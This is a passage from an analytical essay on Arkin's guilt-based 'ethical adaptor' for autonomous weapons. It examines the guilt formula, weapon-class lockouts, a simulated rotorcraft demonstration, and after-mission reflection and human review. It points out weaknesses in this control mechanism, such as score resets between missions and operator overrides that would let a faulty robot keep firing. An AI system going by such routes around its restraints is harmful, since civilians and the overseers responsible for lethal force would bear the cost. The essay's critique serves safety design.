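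A negative result is harmless in the psychologists' model, where it only means that guilt is less likely than not, but it is a problem in the adaptor, which adds each result to a total that Arkin and colleagues say can only rise during a mission. Suppose a robot with a θ of 10 unexpectedly kills one civilian while attacking a target important enough to permit one such death. With the placeholder values for a mission of medium importance, the formula gives 0.75 × (1 − 10) = −6.75, which would lower the robot's guilt score. Counting negative results as zero would easily fix this, and the designers may have done so, but their formula does not include this step.

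### What starts the calculation

The score can rise after human criticism or after a battle damage assessment that finds more harm than the robot predicted. For the assessment, the robot compares noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property separately, and adds guilt if for any type of harm i:

d_i − d̂_i > t_i

Here d_i is the observed harm, d̂_i is the estimated harm and t_i is a margin for error. If the margin for noncombatants is 0, one more death than predicted adds guilt. If it is 1, the robot can kill one more noncombatant than predicted without adding any guilt.

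The margin determines only whether the robot adds guilt. If the excess harm is larger than the margin, the formula counts all of the excess, including the part within the margin.

Arkin and colleagues also say that guilt should follow suspected violations of the robot's ethical constraints. But the prototype's self-assessment compares only amounts of harm, so it would not detect a violation if the robot attacked a protected site and killed no more people than it had predicted.

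### What the formula counts

After a trigger, the adaptor adds up four kinds of harm to get β_j. Each has a placeholder weight:

| Component | Weight (σ_k) |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond those the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian structures beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

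Any friendly casualty raises the robot's guilt to the maximum because such casualties have infinite weight. A noncombatant's death beyond the allowance adds 51 points because it counts twice, once as a death and once for exceeding the allowance.

The row for noncombatant casualties ignores the forecast, so expected deaths add to the guilt score once there is an unexpected one. Suppose the robot predicts five civilian deaths and the target is important enough to allow exactly five. If five people die, the harm matches the estimate and the robot adds no guilt. If a sixth person dies, the formula counts all six deaths at 1 point each and the sixth again at 50, which makes 56 points, including five for the expected deaths.

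Human criticism enters the sum through τ. In the psychologists' model, τ was only a statistical constant, and *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of course slides on Arkin's design, still labels it a scale factor. Arkin and colleagues derive τ from operator input, but they give no rule for turning a complaint into a number. Someone would still have to decide how much a mild rebuke adds compared with an accusation of murder.

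The formula then subtracts θ_i, a fixed amount that the designers set for each robot at the start of the mission. A robot with a higher θ_i is therefore less prone to guilt. Because the formula subtracts θ_i from each incident separately, a robot with a θ_i of 10 could cause ten incidents worth 9 points each without adding any guilt (assuming that negative results count as zero). A single incident worth 90 points would add 80, before any reduction for the mission's importance.

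That reduction comes from the necessity factor, a_j. The demonstration used 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. An incident worth 80 points adds 80 to the score in a low-necessity mission and 40 in a high-necessity one. The factor also reduces the effect of criticism, because τ is inside the brackets it multiplies. An officer's complaint counts for half as much in a high-necessity mission as in a low-necessity one, even if the incident is just as bad.

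A smaller a_j reduces the amount of guilt in the adaptor, but in the psychologists' model it moves everyone's chance of guilt towards one half, which *raises* the chance for people who were unlikely to feel guilty.

Military necessity lowers the robot's guilt in two ways. An important target increases the harm the robot may do before the weights of 50 and 25 apply, and an important mission then reduces the remaining guilt. Neither lowers the guilt from friendly casualties, which is infinite and stays infinite even when halved.

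### Two deaths and a damaged building

The published example is the simulated rotorcraft's bombing of an enemy unit, in which two noncombatants died and the blast badly damaged a civilian building, although the robot had predicted no civilian harm. The mission was of medium importance, so the necessity factor was 0.75. Arkin and colleagues calculate:

Guilt_j = 0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

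No friendly personnel were hurt. The two deaths add 2 points, the misjudged casualties 50 and the misjudged damage 25. The total is 77, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 57.75.

Only 1.5 of these 57.75 points come from the deaths themselves. The other 56.25, or 97%, come from the robot's wrong predictions. With these weights, the score depends much more on how wrong the forecast was than on how many people died. Suppose the robot had instead predicted twenty civilian deaths, the governor had allowed them, and exactly twenty people had died, but the bomb had also damaged a building that the robot expected to spare. The guilt score would be 0.75 × (20 + 25) = 33.75. Two unforeseen deaths with no damage to buildings would produce a higher score, 0.75 × (2 + 50) = 39.

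The score is calculated this way because the governor is supposed to weigh the predicted deaths before the attack, while the adaptor is meant to catch a robot whose predictions have gone wrong. The guilt score should therefore not be read as a measure of the harm a robot has done.

The first product in the example, 0 × ∞, is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. Arkin and colleagues evidently count it as zero, as they need to, since an absence of friendly casualties should add no guilt. But under the standard rules for decimal numbers in software, zero times infinity gives a special value called "not a number", and adding anything to it also gives "not a number". A test of whether that value is greater than a threshold is always false. A robot programmed literally from the published formula would therefore keep all its weapons for the rest of the mission if its first mistake harmed only civilians,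 no matter how many people it killed afterwards, even on its own side.

The prototype did take weapons away, so its software must avoid this problem, perhaps with a very large finite weight or a separate rule that sets the score to the maximum after any friendly casualty. Either would work, but the separate rule would be clearer.

The example also omits θ, which is the same as setting it to zero, so nothing is deducted. A θ of 10 would have reduced the result to 0.75 × (77 − 10) = 50.25. θ is the only term that represents a difference between individuals, and it gave the psychologists' model its threshold. Yet the only calculation that Arkin and colleagues work through in their overview omits it. The example omits τ as well. Ground forces discovered the two deaths, but their report went into the damage assessment and did not count as criticism.

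### One misestimate or two deaths?

The definition of the third component does not fit the number in the example. Arkin and colleagues define it as the *number* of noncombatant casualties beyond those that military necessity allows. Two people died and the robot had predicted none, yet the example enters 1. Entering 2 gives:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (2 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 95.25

The guilt limit in the demonstration was 100. The attack uses up a little over half of that limit on one reading and nearly all of it on the other.

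Arkin and colleagues explain the 1 by saying that the robot predicted no harm and "low levels" of it occurred, which they treat as an underestimate "of a single magnitude". This suggests that the software sorts harm into levels such as none and low, and counts how many levels the forecast was off by. Their description of the weights also refers to the magnitude of the misestimate. So the prototype probably worked in levels, and the definition is probably loosely worded. It is still strange that a badly damaged building counts as low damage.

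The choice makes little difference when one person dies and a great deal when several do. This table shows the guilt from unforeseen deaths alone, in a mission of medium importance:

| Unforeseen deaths | Counting levels, if all are "low" | Counting people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.25 | 38.25 |
| 2 | 39 | 76.5 |
| 3 | 39.75 | 114.75 |

If the adaptor counts people, three unforeseen deaths take the robot past its limit in a single attack. If it counts levels, the second and third deaths each add less than a point unless one of them brings the toll to the next level, which raises the score by at least 37.5. The result then depends on where the designers set the boundary between low and the next level, which the overview does not specify.

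It is also unclear where to start counting. The heavily weighted components are defined as harm beyond what military necessity allows, but in the example they measure harm beyond what the robot predicted. Arkin and colleagues connect the two by noting that the robot considers the target's importance when it chooses its weapon, and so when it makes its prediction. But a robot may predict no deaths in an attack for which it could have accepted three. If two people then die, their deaths add 1.5 points when counted from the allowance, but 39 or 76.5 when counted from the prediction.

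Anyone rebuilding the adaptor from this description would first have to answer both questions, because two programmers could follow it faithfully and still produce robots that react very differently to the same two deaths.

### The running total

After each incident, the adaptor adds the new amount to the guilt score, V_guilt:

new V_guilt = old V_guilt + Guilt_ij

If the rotorcraft starts at zero, its score after the first attack is 57.75, which is high enough for it to lose its bombs. In a second attack, more noncombatants die than the robot predicted, and the score reaches the limit of 100. The overview gives no figures for this attack, but it must have added at least 42.25 points. One more unforeseen death would have added only 38.25, bringing the total to 96, so the robot must have killed more than one person unless the attack also damaged a building. Two deaths would have been enough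 to reach the limit if the adaptor counted people, but it would have taken seven if the adaptor counted the deaths as a single low level.

The total does not show what kind of harm produced it. Smits and De Boeck found a similar problem with their students, who expected to feel about equally guilty for wounding a friend with a cutting remark and for losing a borrowed jacket, even though the remark felt more like breaking a norm and losing the jacket made them want more to put things right. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they kept the components separate. A robot with a score of 39 may have killed two people when it expected to kill none, or it may have killed two people it expected to kill and badly misjudged the damage to a building, or a commander may have complained. Finding out which would require the records of the individual incidents.

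Time does not lower the score either. The psychologists who collected the situations asked the students how long their guilt had lasted and what had made it go away, but the adaptor's calculation includes neither factor. A robot that bombs the wrong building in the first hour of a mission still has the same guilt score in the twentieth, however well it has behaved since, unless an operator uses an override.

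## Weapon limits during the mission

The guilt score has no effect on the robot until it crosses a threshold. Arkin's 2007 design had only one threshold, the guilt limit, and one rule:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ø

P_l-ethical is the set of lethal responses that count as ethical, and ø means the set is empty. The ethical governor allows a lethal response only if it belongs to this set, so once the set is empty, the governor must block every attack. Arkin and colleagues write that this holds "under any circumstances". The robot cannot fire even if the target is lawful, no civilian is near it and the rules of engagement require an attack. It also could not fire to rescue soldiers under attack unless a human operator used an override.

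Under this rule, the score rises gradually, but the robot's conduct changes only once. With a limit of 100, the robot fights the same way at a score of 99 as at 0. LaGrandeur objected to treating guilt as either true or false. He was writing about the 2007 report, and his objection fits that version much better than the later one.

The 2009 prototype, which Arkin and Ulam presented in *An ethical adaptor*, added intermediate steps before the guilt limit. It groups the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power. High explosives might form one class, for example, and a chain gun (a motor-driven automatic cannon) another. Each class has its own guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. When the score exceeds a class's threshold, the adaptor switches off every weapon in that class for the rest of the mission. At the guilt limit, which the designer or commander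 sets, it switches off the remaining weapons.

The overview is inconsistent about this last step. In the formula, the robot loses all its weapons when its score *exceeds* the limit, but in the published demonstration it loses them when the score *reaches* the limit. The designers want any friendly casualty to produce the maximum guilt. If their software did this by setting the score to exactly 100, a robot that tested for "more than 100" could kill a friendly soldier and keep firing, so the test should be "100 or more".

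### Why the weapons stay off

Arkin and colleagues allow the guilt score only to rise during a mission, and they also make the final weapons lock permanent, whatever happens to the score later. The permanent lock would be redundant if the score could never fall, but their published formula can produce negative amounts of guilt, and a software fault could reset the total. In either case, the robot's weapons would stay locked.

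The designers are this strict because they believe that when the results of a robot's attacks are uncertain or its predictions turn out wrong, the robot should become only less destructive. This makes sense because nothing that happens during the mission repairs a faulty prediction. Suppose a robot underestimates how far a blast carries in narrow streets. Ten clean attacks in open country would not correct that error. If they lowered the robot's guilt score, it could regain its bombs and then use them in a narrow street. People have better reason to trust the robot again after an after-action review, in which they look into what went wrong.

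The published rules require a review only after the total lock, and they switch off a weapon class only until the mission ends. A robot that finished one mission with a score of 96, just short of the limit, could begin the next with all its bombs, and no rule would require anyone to examine why it had lost them. Requiring a review after any loss of weapons would close this gap.

A robot with locked weapons can stay in the field and carry on with reconnaissance or surveillance. Respondents to Arkin's survey found reconnaissance the most acceptable role for military robots. Keeping the robot useful also gives its commander less reason to override the lock.

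However, the lock blocks only the robot's own attacks, so the robot can still report targets to others. If it lost its weapons because it had mistaken farmers for fighters, it may keep reporting farmers as fighters to an artillery crew or another drone. A simple precaution would be to attach the guilt score to every report as a signal to check the target.

### The rotorcraft's second attack

In the demonstration, a simulated rotorcraft patrols between two kill zones during a declared war, with orders to attack any enemy combatants it identifies there. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in a separate weapon class. Its first attack, with a bomb, gives it a guilt score of 57.75, which depends on the designers' placeholder weights.

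That is enough for the adaptor to switch off the bombs but not the missiles. Arkin and colleagues do not publish the class thresholds, but the one for bombs must have been below 57.75, and the one for missiles must have been at least that high.

The rotorcraft flies to the second kill zone and finds another target. Its bombs are no longer available, so it has to use its Hellfire missiles. The attack kills more noncombatants than predicted, and the robot's guilt score reaches the limit, which the designers arbitrarily set at 100. The adaptor then switches off the missiles and the chain gun at the same time. The demonstration therefore never shows the robot fighting with only its gun, the stage that raises the hardest questions about the design.

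The software worked as designed. In his final report to the Army, Arkin calls this a "proof of concept demonstration" and says it shows the mechanism is useful for altering behaviour. That claim is fair if altering behaviour means changing which weapons the robot can use.

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin writes that the adaptor changes the robot's behaviour so that guilt-inducing events will be less likely to recur. His only support is that simulation results show the adaptor "in operation". In the rotorcraft scenario, such an event did recur. The robot unexpectedly killed civilians with bombs, lost the use of its bombs, and then unexpectedly killed more civilians with missiles.

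The designers chose the scenario's data arbitrarily and needed a second bad attack to demonstrate the total lock, so this is not evidence that the adaptor fails, either. The rotorcraft demonstration did not measure civilian deaths or the number of targets destroyed. To learn whether weapon limits save lives, researchers would have to compare both over many missions, with and without the limits.

### Acting after people have died

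LaGrandeur's objection that artificial guilt begins only after an atrocity applies to both versions of the rule. The designers can answer that the adaptor is a second line of defence. The first is the ethical governor, which checks each attack beforehand. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*.

This is a good answer for attacks that the robot can recognise as unlawful. It helps much less when the governor has approved an attack because of a bad estimate, which is the kind of case the adaptor exists for. Neither component protects the first people killed by such an error.

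Arkin and colleagues also argue that a robot "willing and able to throw down one's arms" after unexpected events is better than one without such a mechanism. "Willing" is inaccurate because the robot has no choice, but the comparison is hard to dispute if everything else stays the same. It supports adding the adaptor to a robot that somebody has already decided to send into battle, but not sending the robot in the first place, which is what LaGrandeur doubts. If the adaptor reassured a commander enough to send a robot he would otherwise have kept back, civilians could end up worse off.

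The delay could also be longer than in the demonstration, where nearby troops found the dead before the rotorcraft reached its second kill zone. Neither version of the rule makes a robot hold its fire while it waits for a damage assessment, so with no friendly troops nearby, it could bomb several more targets before anybody counted the dead at the first. The designers could reduce this risk by forbidding the robot to reuse a weapon class until it received a damage assessment for the last attack with that class.

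Each robot also keeps its own guilt score. If twenty robots run the same faulty software, locking one robot's weapon does not restrain the other nineteen, and each of them can kill people before it loses a weapon. A human commander who learned that one gun had a defective sight would check every gun of the same model. The adaptor would be more useful if a serious error by one robot also restricted the others that shared its software.

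### Smaller weapons, more attacks

Arkin and colleagues expect the loss of the bombs to reduce unintended harm, because the remaining weapons are less destructive. But they describe the bombs as "potentially more effective" than the missiles. If a weaker weapon fails to destroy the target, the rules of engagement may still require the robot to attack it, and the governor could approve another attempt.

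What matters is the harm done for each target destroyed. Suppose a weapon has a probability p of destroying the target and kills h civilians per attack on average. If the robot keeps attacking until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance, it needs 1/p attacks on average and kills h/p civilians. The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison can go either way:

| Weapon | Chance of success (p) | Civilian deaths per attack (h) | Attacks needed (1/p) | Civilian deaths per target (h/p) |
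|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Missile | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| Chain gun | 0.2 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 |

Here, replacing bombs with missiles saves lives, but also removing the missiles makes the robot more dangerous to civilians than it was at the start. This is because the chain gun kills the most people per target, even though it kills the fewest per attack.

Real weapons could produce a similar pattern. A robot that loses its guided bombs could still strike about as accurately with Hellfires, which are guided missiles, but a chain gun fires unguided shells that scatter. Because the adaptor ranks weapons by destructive power, the robot may keep its least accurate weapon the longest.

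The substitution has a further problem. The governor selects a bomb when it estimates that the other ways to destroy the target would do more harm. Taking the bomb away forces it to use an option that it would otherwise have rejected.

The best reply is that the adaptor removes the bombs because those estimates have failed. If nobody can trust the robot's predictions, it makes sense to limit the damage a wrong one can do, and a small warhead usually kills fewer bystanders than a large one. This argument is good when the robot has misjudged the size of a blast, as the rotorcraft seems to have done when it damaged the building. It is weaker when the robot has misidentified its target, because a missile will kill a family in a car as surely as a bomb will if the robot mistakes them for enemy soldiers.

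The governor can also block a gun attack if it predicts too much harm, and the adaptor assesses every new attack. A series of gun attacks that did more harm than predicted would soon bring the robot to its guilt limit. But if the robot needed five attacks to destroy a target, and each killed one civilian as predicted, its guilt score would not change.

To reduce cases of mistaken identity, the designers could have made a rising guilt score increase the certainty a robot needs before it attacks. Arkin's architecture, as Briggs describes it, already prevents a behaviour from producing a response when the robot's certainty about what it perceives falls below a threshold. Raising that threshold would mean that a robot that had killed the wrong people needed better evidence before attacking anyone else, with any weapon. Arkin and colleagues suggest that a robot could manoeuvre to get a better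 look at an uncertain target instead of shooting first. A higher threshold would not stop a robot that was certain and wrong, but it would address the cause of some mistakes, whereas a smaller weapon only reduces the damage they do.

### Could the robot just count the dead?

A much simpler rule would switch off all the robot's weapons after the first civilian death the robot had not predicted. This rule would be easy to understand and would need no weights. In the demonstration, it would have stopped the rotorcraft after its first attack, and the noncombatants in the second kill zone would have survived.

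The robot is supposed to stop all lethal action at once after one unexpected friendly casualty, but after a civilian's death it normally loses the use of only some of its weapons, or none.

The strongest argument for tolerating more deaths is that a well-functioning robot can be unlucky. If a robot correctly estimates that one in fifty of its attacks will kill a passer-by, a one-death rule would still disarm it on about 18% of ten-attack missions. A rule that waited for a third death would disarm it on only about one such mission in a thousand. An enemy who learned of a one-death rule could also disarm a robot by sending a single civilian into its line of fire. But waiting for a third death would let a badly faulty robot kill two more people before it stopped.

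These are reasons to allow more than one death, but a robot could do so without a guilt score by counting unforeseen deaths and stopping at three. The same count could be used to remove weapons gradually, with the robot losing its bombs after the first death, its missiles after the second and its gun after the third.

The score's main advantage is that it combines different kinds of evidence. With the placeholder values for a mission of medium importance, if a badly misjudged attack on an area with no people damages one civilian building, it adds 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 points. Six such attacks would take the robot past its limit even if nobody died. A rule that counted only deaths would miss all six, although they would be a clear warning that the robot underestimated its blasts. The score can also include human criticism, so a series of complaints and small errors could restrict a robot even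 if none of them would do so alone.

The disadvantage is that the score hides the decision about how many people the robot may kill by mistake. The table below uses the placeholder weights and necessity factors, with a guilt limit of 100. It assumes that each attack kills one civilian the robot did not expect to kill and does no other unforeseen harm, that nobody criticises the robot, and that its individual guilt threshold, θ, is zero.

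| Importance of the mission | Guilt from each attack | Unforeseen deaths before all weapons are off |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | 2 |
| Medium | 38.25 | 3 |
| High | 25.5 | 4 |

A commander who sets the guilt limit at 100 has in effect accepted these numbers of deaths, but he would have to calculate them himself to know what they are. If he raised the limit to 110, the numbers for low and high importance would rise to 3 and 5, while medium would stay at 3. He could easily approve the change without noticing that it allows the robot to kill another civilian.

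Separate allowances would avoid this. The commander could order the robot to stop after, say, two unforeseen deaths, six wrongly damaged buildings or three upheld complaints, and lower those numbers for a mission near a town. A military lawyer could object to any of them before the robot took off. Separate allowances would not stop a robot that came close to every limit without reaching one. A combined score could, but designers would need weights based on evidence to know when such a combination was dangerous, and the placeholders are not based on evidence.

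## Reflection after the mission

In Arkin's design, two processes after the mission correct the mistake that raised a robot's guilt score, since taking away its weapons does not. In *after-action reflection*, the robot would work out what raised the score and add prohibitions to its own rules. People must also carry out an *after-action review* of the mission before a robot that has reached its guilt limit may use force again.

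Arkin and colleagues treat review and reflection as the same thing in their 2012 overview. They mention the review in one sentence and refer to "this after-action reflection" in the next. But a robot could pass its review without learning anything. If the reviewers decided that nobody could have prevented the deaths, they could unlock the weapons and send the robot out again with the same software.

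### What Arkin planned

In the 2007 report and the book based on it, a human assessor or a high guilt score at the end of a mission could start the reflection. Arkin expected that an officer able to judge the robot's ethical conduct would supervise the process. The system would review the episode and revise its constraints or the settings of its behaviours, but only to make them more restrictive. He compared this to learning from a single example, since the robot would write a constraint after one bad episode and apply it in every relevantly similar situation. Before the next mission, the responsibility advisor would notify the operator of the changes.

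The main difficulty is deciding which situations are relevantly similar, and Arkin left that open. Five years later, Arkin and colleagues wrote that the reflective component "remains to be implemented". No published implementation appears to have followed.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a more recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a way to score how ready an autonomous weapon is for a particular mission before it is sent to war. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they plan to simulate many variants of the mission and check how well the weapon keeps to the law in each. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it only just meets the legal requirements, and added letters mark ethical abilities that go beyond the law. The scheme has no guilt score and does not revise a weapon's rules after the weapon has killed somebody.

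### A building that was not empty

Suppose a robot classifies a warehouse as empty, bombs it at night and kills six people sleeping inside. The robot had predicted no deaths, so its guilt score rises. To prevent similar deaths, the reflection software would have to identify which part of the attack went wrong.

The camera may have been broken. It may also have worked exactly as its makers promised while the robot drew the wrong conclusion from it. Say that 30% of warehouses in the area have people in them at night, and that the camera fails to detect them 40% of the time but never reports people who are not there (these figures are invented). The chance that somebody is inside after the camera has detected nobody is then:

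(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

If the robot treated this 15% as zero, its sensor worked but its estimate was wrong. If it calculated the 15% correctly and its rules still allowed the attack, the rules were at fault. The bomb may also have hit the wrong warehouse, or the six people may have walked in after the robot released it.

| What went wrong | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
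| The camera was faulty | A test of the camera | Repair it |
| The robot treated "nobody detected" as "nobody there" | The camera's miss rate and how often people sleep in such buildings | Correct the estimator |
| The bomb hit the wrong building | The position of the crater | Repair the guidance system |
| The rules accepted a risk that the robot had estimated correctly | The robot's log of its estimate and decision | Add a prohibition |
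| The people arrived too late for the robot to react | The time at which they went in | None, unless it keeps happening |

Arkin and colleagues mention only one remedy in their overview, a new prohibition, and it directly addresses only the faulty rule. A prohibition could also serve as a workaround for a bad estimator, protecting people until engineers corrected it. It would do little about a faulty guidance system unless it banned the weapon altogether.

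The robot also cannot get some of the evidence. Its camera recorded nobody, so the footage cannot show when the six people went in. Somebody would have to ask a neighbour, who might know.

The robot could at least keep good records. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposes that an autonomous weapon create a time-stamped file every time it detects a target. The file would hold the sensor readings, the weapon's classification of the target, and details of other targets and friendly systems nearby. Investigators could use it like an aircraft's black box. The newer test method from Arkin and colleagues keeps separate records of what a weapon senses, how it reasons about the context, and how it reasons about the attack. Dividing a combat log the same way would make it much easier to tell whether an error came from a camera that missed something or from a bad estimate.

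### Learning what causes harm

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, argue that a robot's morality should develop from its own experience. Their standard example is a robot that watches one person hit another. To respond well, the robot has to recognise that the victim is hurt and that the other person caused it. They argue that a robot that doesn't understand causes cannot judge accurately who did what, choose a suitable response to a wrong, or connect its feelings with events.

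They think engineers can build much of this ability, because people see causes in very simple movements. In one experiment they cite, volunteers watched animations in which a fireball harmed a cone or a cylinder, and judged which of two versions was worse. The versions differed in physical features such as force, distance and contact. A model that used only physical features predicted 80% of the choices.

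This kind of perception could help a robot work out whether its own bomb or somebody else's shell destroyed the warehouse. But in the example, the bomb clearly killed the six people. The mistake happened inside the robot, between the camera image and the decision to attack, where there is no movement to watch.

Their account of how a robot learns consequences has more to offer. In their model, the emotional value of a situation after an event is the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected:

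V(E_t+1) = V(E_t) − V(E′_t)

The ethical adaptor does a similar subtraction when it compares the damage with its forecast, and it adds the result to a running total. Balkenius and colleagues instead relate their subtraction to reinforcement learning, in which an outcome worse than expected lowers the value the robot assigns to that action in that situation. A robot that learned this way would become less likely to bomb warehouses at night.

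Balkenius and colleagues point out that simple reinforcement strengthens or weakens a behaviour without recording what the behaviour led to. They recommend that the robot also store pairs of actions and outcomes, ⟨a_i, o_i⟩, which it can search in either direction. It could look up what usually follows an action, or start from an outcome, such as dead civilians, and find the actions that led to it. This is close to what reflection needs, provided that the stored action includes the right details. For example, recording that the robot bombed a warehouse would not help much, but adding that it had seen only the roof might.

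The paper is an outline, and its robot would learn in settings where mistakes do little harm. A household robot can watch many shoves and slaps, but LaGrandeur's objection about the number of atrocities needed for learning would apply to an armed robot that learned from its own bombing. Balkenius and colleagues reduce this problem by letting robots learn from what others do, so an armed robot could perhaps learn from the records of earlier attacks by human crews. What it learned would then depend on how honestly those crews and their commanders had recorded their mistakes.

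### Writing the prohibition

Once somebody has found the cause, the system has to turn it into a rule. The narrowest rule that fits the example would forbid bombing that warehouse, which would prevent nothing because the warehouse no longer exists. The broadest would forbid bombing any building. That would make the robot nearly useless in a town, and its commander would soon look for ways to override it.

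Many rules lie between these extremes, and one attack cannot show which is right. The robot could stop bombing warehouses, buildings with concrete roofs, buildings at night, or buildings that nobody had watched for the previous few hours. Any of these rules would have saved the six people. Earlier attacks could narrow the choice. If the robot had bombed twenty concrete-roofed buildings after watching each one all evening, and every one had turned out to be empty, the watching would seem to matter more than the roof. But this works only if somebody checked those twenty buildings, and armies have little reason to search the ruins of a building they believe was empty.

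The most obvious rule, a ban on bombing buildings with people inside, would have made no difference. The robot had classified the warehouse as empty, so the ban would not have applied. Balkenius and colleagues criticise explicit rules for this sort of reason, because such rules may have no connection with what a robot can perceive. A useful prohibition has to refer to something the robot can check. In the format that the ethical governor uses, it might look like this:

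TargetIsBuilding AND NOT InteriorRecentlyObserved

This rule would stop the robot from bombing any building unless one of its sources had recently seen inside. It is a good rule for the warehouse because it applies when the robot doesn't know what is inside, as well as when it knows of a danger. But the governor can test the rule only if another part of the software reports whether a source has recently seen inside. If no such report exists, a programmer has to create it, so the robot cannot finish its reflection alone.

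The simulations Arkin now proposes for rating weapons could also help engineers choose between candidate rules. They could run the warehouse mission thousands of times, varying the building, the time of day and the people sleeping inside, and count the deaths each rule prevented and the lawful attacks it blocked. The results would depend on where the engineers placed the simulated people. If they used the robot's assumption that nobody sleeps in warehouses, every rule would look unnecessary.

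Arkin sensibly requires learned changes to be more restrictive, but a more restrictive rule isn't always safer. If the robot learned not to bomb warehouses at night, it might wait until morning, when the workers had arrived.

### Whether the robot should learn by itself

Musandu criticises the ethical governor because it has no autonomous learning, depends entirely on people to adjust it, and does not share what it learns with other weapons. He adds that a robot that has carried out a permitted attack cannot learn that the attack was a violation. This last point overlooks the adaptor, which registers when an attack does more harm than predicted. But he is right that the current system depends on people to correct it. Nobody seems to have built the reflection component, so any new rule has to come from a person.

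Musandu's alternative also depends on people. His weapon would learn more about targeting after each mission, but new methods of constraining its attacks would come into use during servicing. He accepts unsupervised learning, in which a machine finds patterns without human-labelled examples, only for checking or restraining attacks, which is close to Arkin's own position. One of his switching rules, called "Gotcha", fits badly with this limit because it lets a weapon learn by observation that a target is hostile and then attack. He deliberately leaves out a specific learning method, so he doesn't explain how a robot would learn the right lesson from the warehouse.

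For this job, dependence on people is less of a defect than Musandu suggests. Software could search the records, propose a prohibition and list the past attacks it would have blocked. People could then reject a prohibition that would only move the bombing to the morning, and install a good one in every robot with the same fault. They would also have to remove old prohibitions, because a system that can only add them will eventually block most lawful attacks. For example, an emergency ban on bombing concrete-roofed buildings should end when engineers have fixed the estimator that made it necessary. Musandu similarly worries that the governor could become a "choke" on legitimate action.

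### When the score should return to zero

Arkin and colleagues let the guilt score rise only during a mission, which implies that the next mission starts from zero. The score's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as a mission. With the designers' placeholder values, a robot on a mission of medium importance stays below its limit after two attacks that each unexpectedly kill one person, if nothing else adds to its score. It could kill two people this way on each of ten missions in a row without anyone having to review the twenty deaths. A commander could also reset the score by declaring one mission over and starting another.

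This would not happen if the score carried over between missions until people had examined the incidents. The same robot would then reach its limit at the third death, even if the deaths happened on different missions.

Resetting a faulty robot's guilt to zero without correcting the fault gives it a new allowance but leaves it just as likely to make the same mistakes. With the same placeholder values, it would kill three more people before it locked again, and another three after every further reset. The zero would also mislead the next commander, who might reasonably think the robot had been behaving well.

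The reviewers should return the score to zero once they have identified the cause, engineers have corrected it, and the robot has passed a test that includes a replay of the original attack. The score is evidence about one combination of hardware, software and rules. If engineers have replaced the estimator that caused the deaths at the warehouse, those deaths are weak evidence about the new one.

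Bad luck is harder to deal with because it leaves nothing to correct. Reviewers who conclude that the six people entered the warehouse at the last moment can fairly reset the score, but they should keep the incident on file. If the same thing happens at four warehouses, the robot probably has a fault that the reviewers missed. When they cannot find a cause, the safest course is to keep the weapons involved switched off.

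### The people who carry out the review

All of this depends on a competent investigation. Arkin and colleagues describe the after-action review only briefly. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that if two people insisted on an attack the robot had refused, the system would send a message to military lawyers for later review. Lawyers can judge whether an attack was legal, but they would need engineers to find a bad estimator.

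Armed forces already investigate civilian deaths, with mixed results. In the United States, military staff usually begin by comparing a report of deaths with strike records and video to decide whether it is credible. A commander may then appoint an officer to gather documents and statements, establish what went wrong and recommend changes or discipline. In 2021 The New York Times published an analysis of more than 1,300 of these initial assessments from the air war against Islamic State. By its count, investigators visited the site of the strike in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Without site visits or interviews, an investigation would rarely discover when people had entered a warehouse.

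A thorough investigation can find several causes for one attack. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had taken off early without a full briefing, and a data link had failed. Their targeting system then pointed them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description of their target. The hospital was on a list of protected sites that the crew did not have on board. Another prohibition on attacking hospitals would not have prevented the attack. Reflection software that looked for a single cause would have missed the others.

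The military published its findings on Kunduz almost seven months after the attack. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general presented his conclusions about nine weeks later. Dutch jets bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. An independent Dutch commission did not report on it until January 2025.

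Most commanders would not leave a useful robot locked for seven months. They would be tempted to ask for a quick review, override the lock, or send an identical robot with a clean score. Reviewers could relieve some of this pressure by issuing an early provisional finding and returning only the weapons unconnected with the deaths, but only if they already knew roughly what had gone wrong.

In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan meant to improve the Pentagon's investigations. The plan set common standards for responding to civilian harm, placed specialists in military commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study incidents and share the lessons. The center was the closest human equivalent to a robot's reflection after a mission, because someone has to compare many attacks to notice that crews keep misjudging the same kind of building.

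In early 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the centre and the policy office that worked on the same problem. The department could not formally abolish the centre alone because Congress had required it by law, but without staff the centre would be unable to investigate anything. With fewer specialists, locked robots would either wait longer for review or return to combat after reviewers had learned less about why people died.

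## Setting the weights and thresholds

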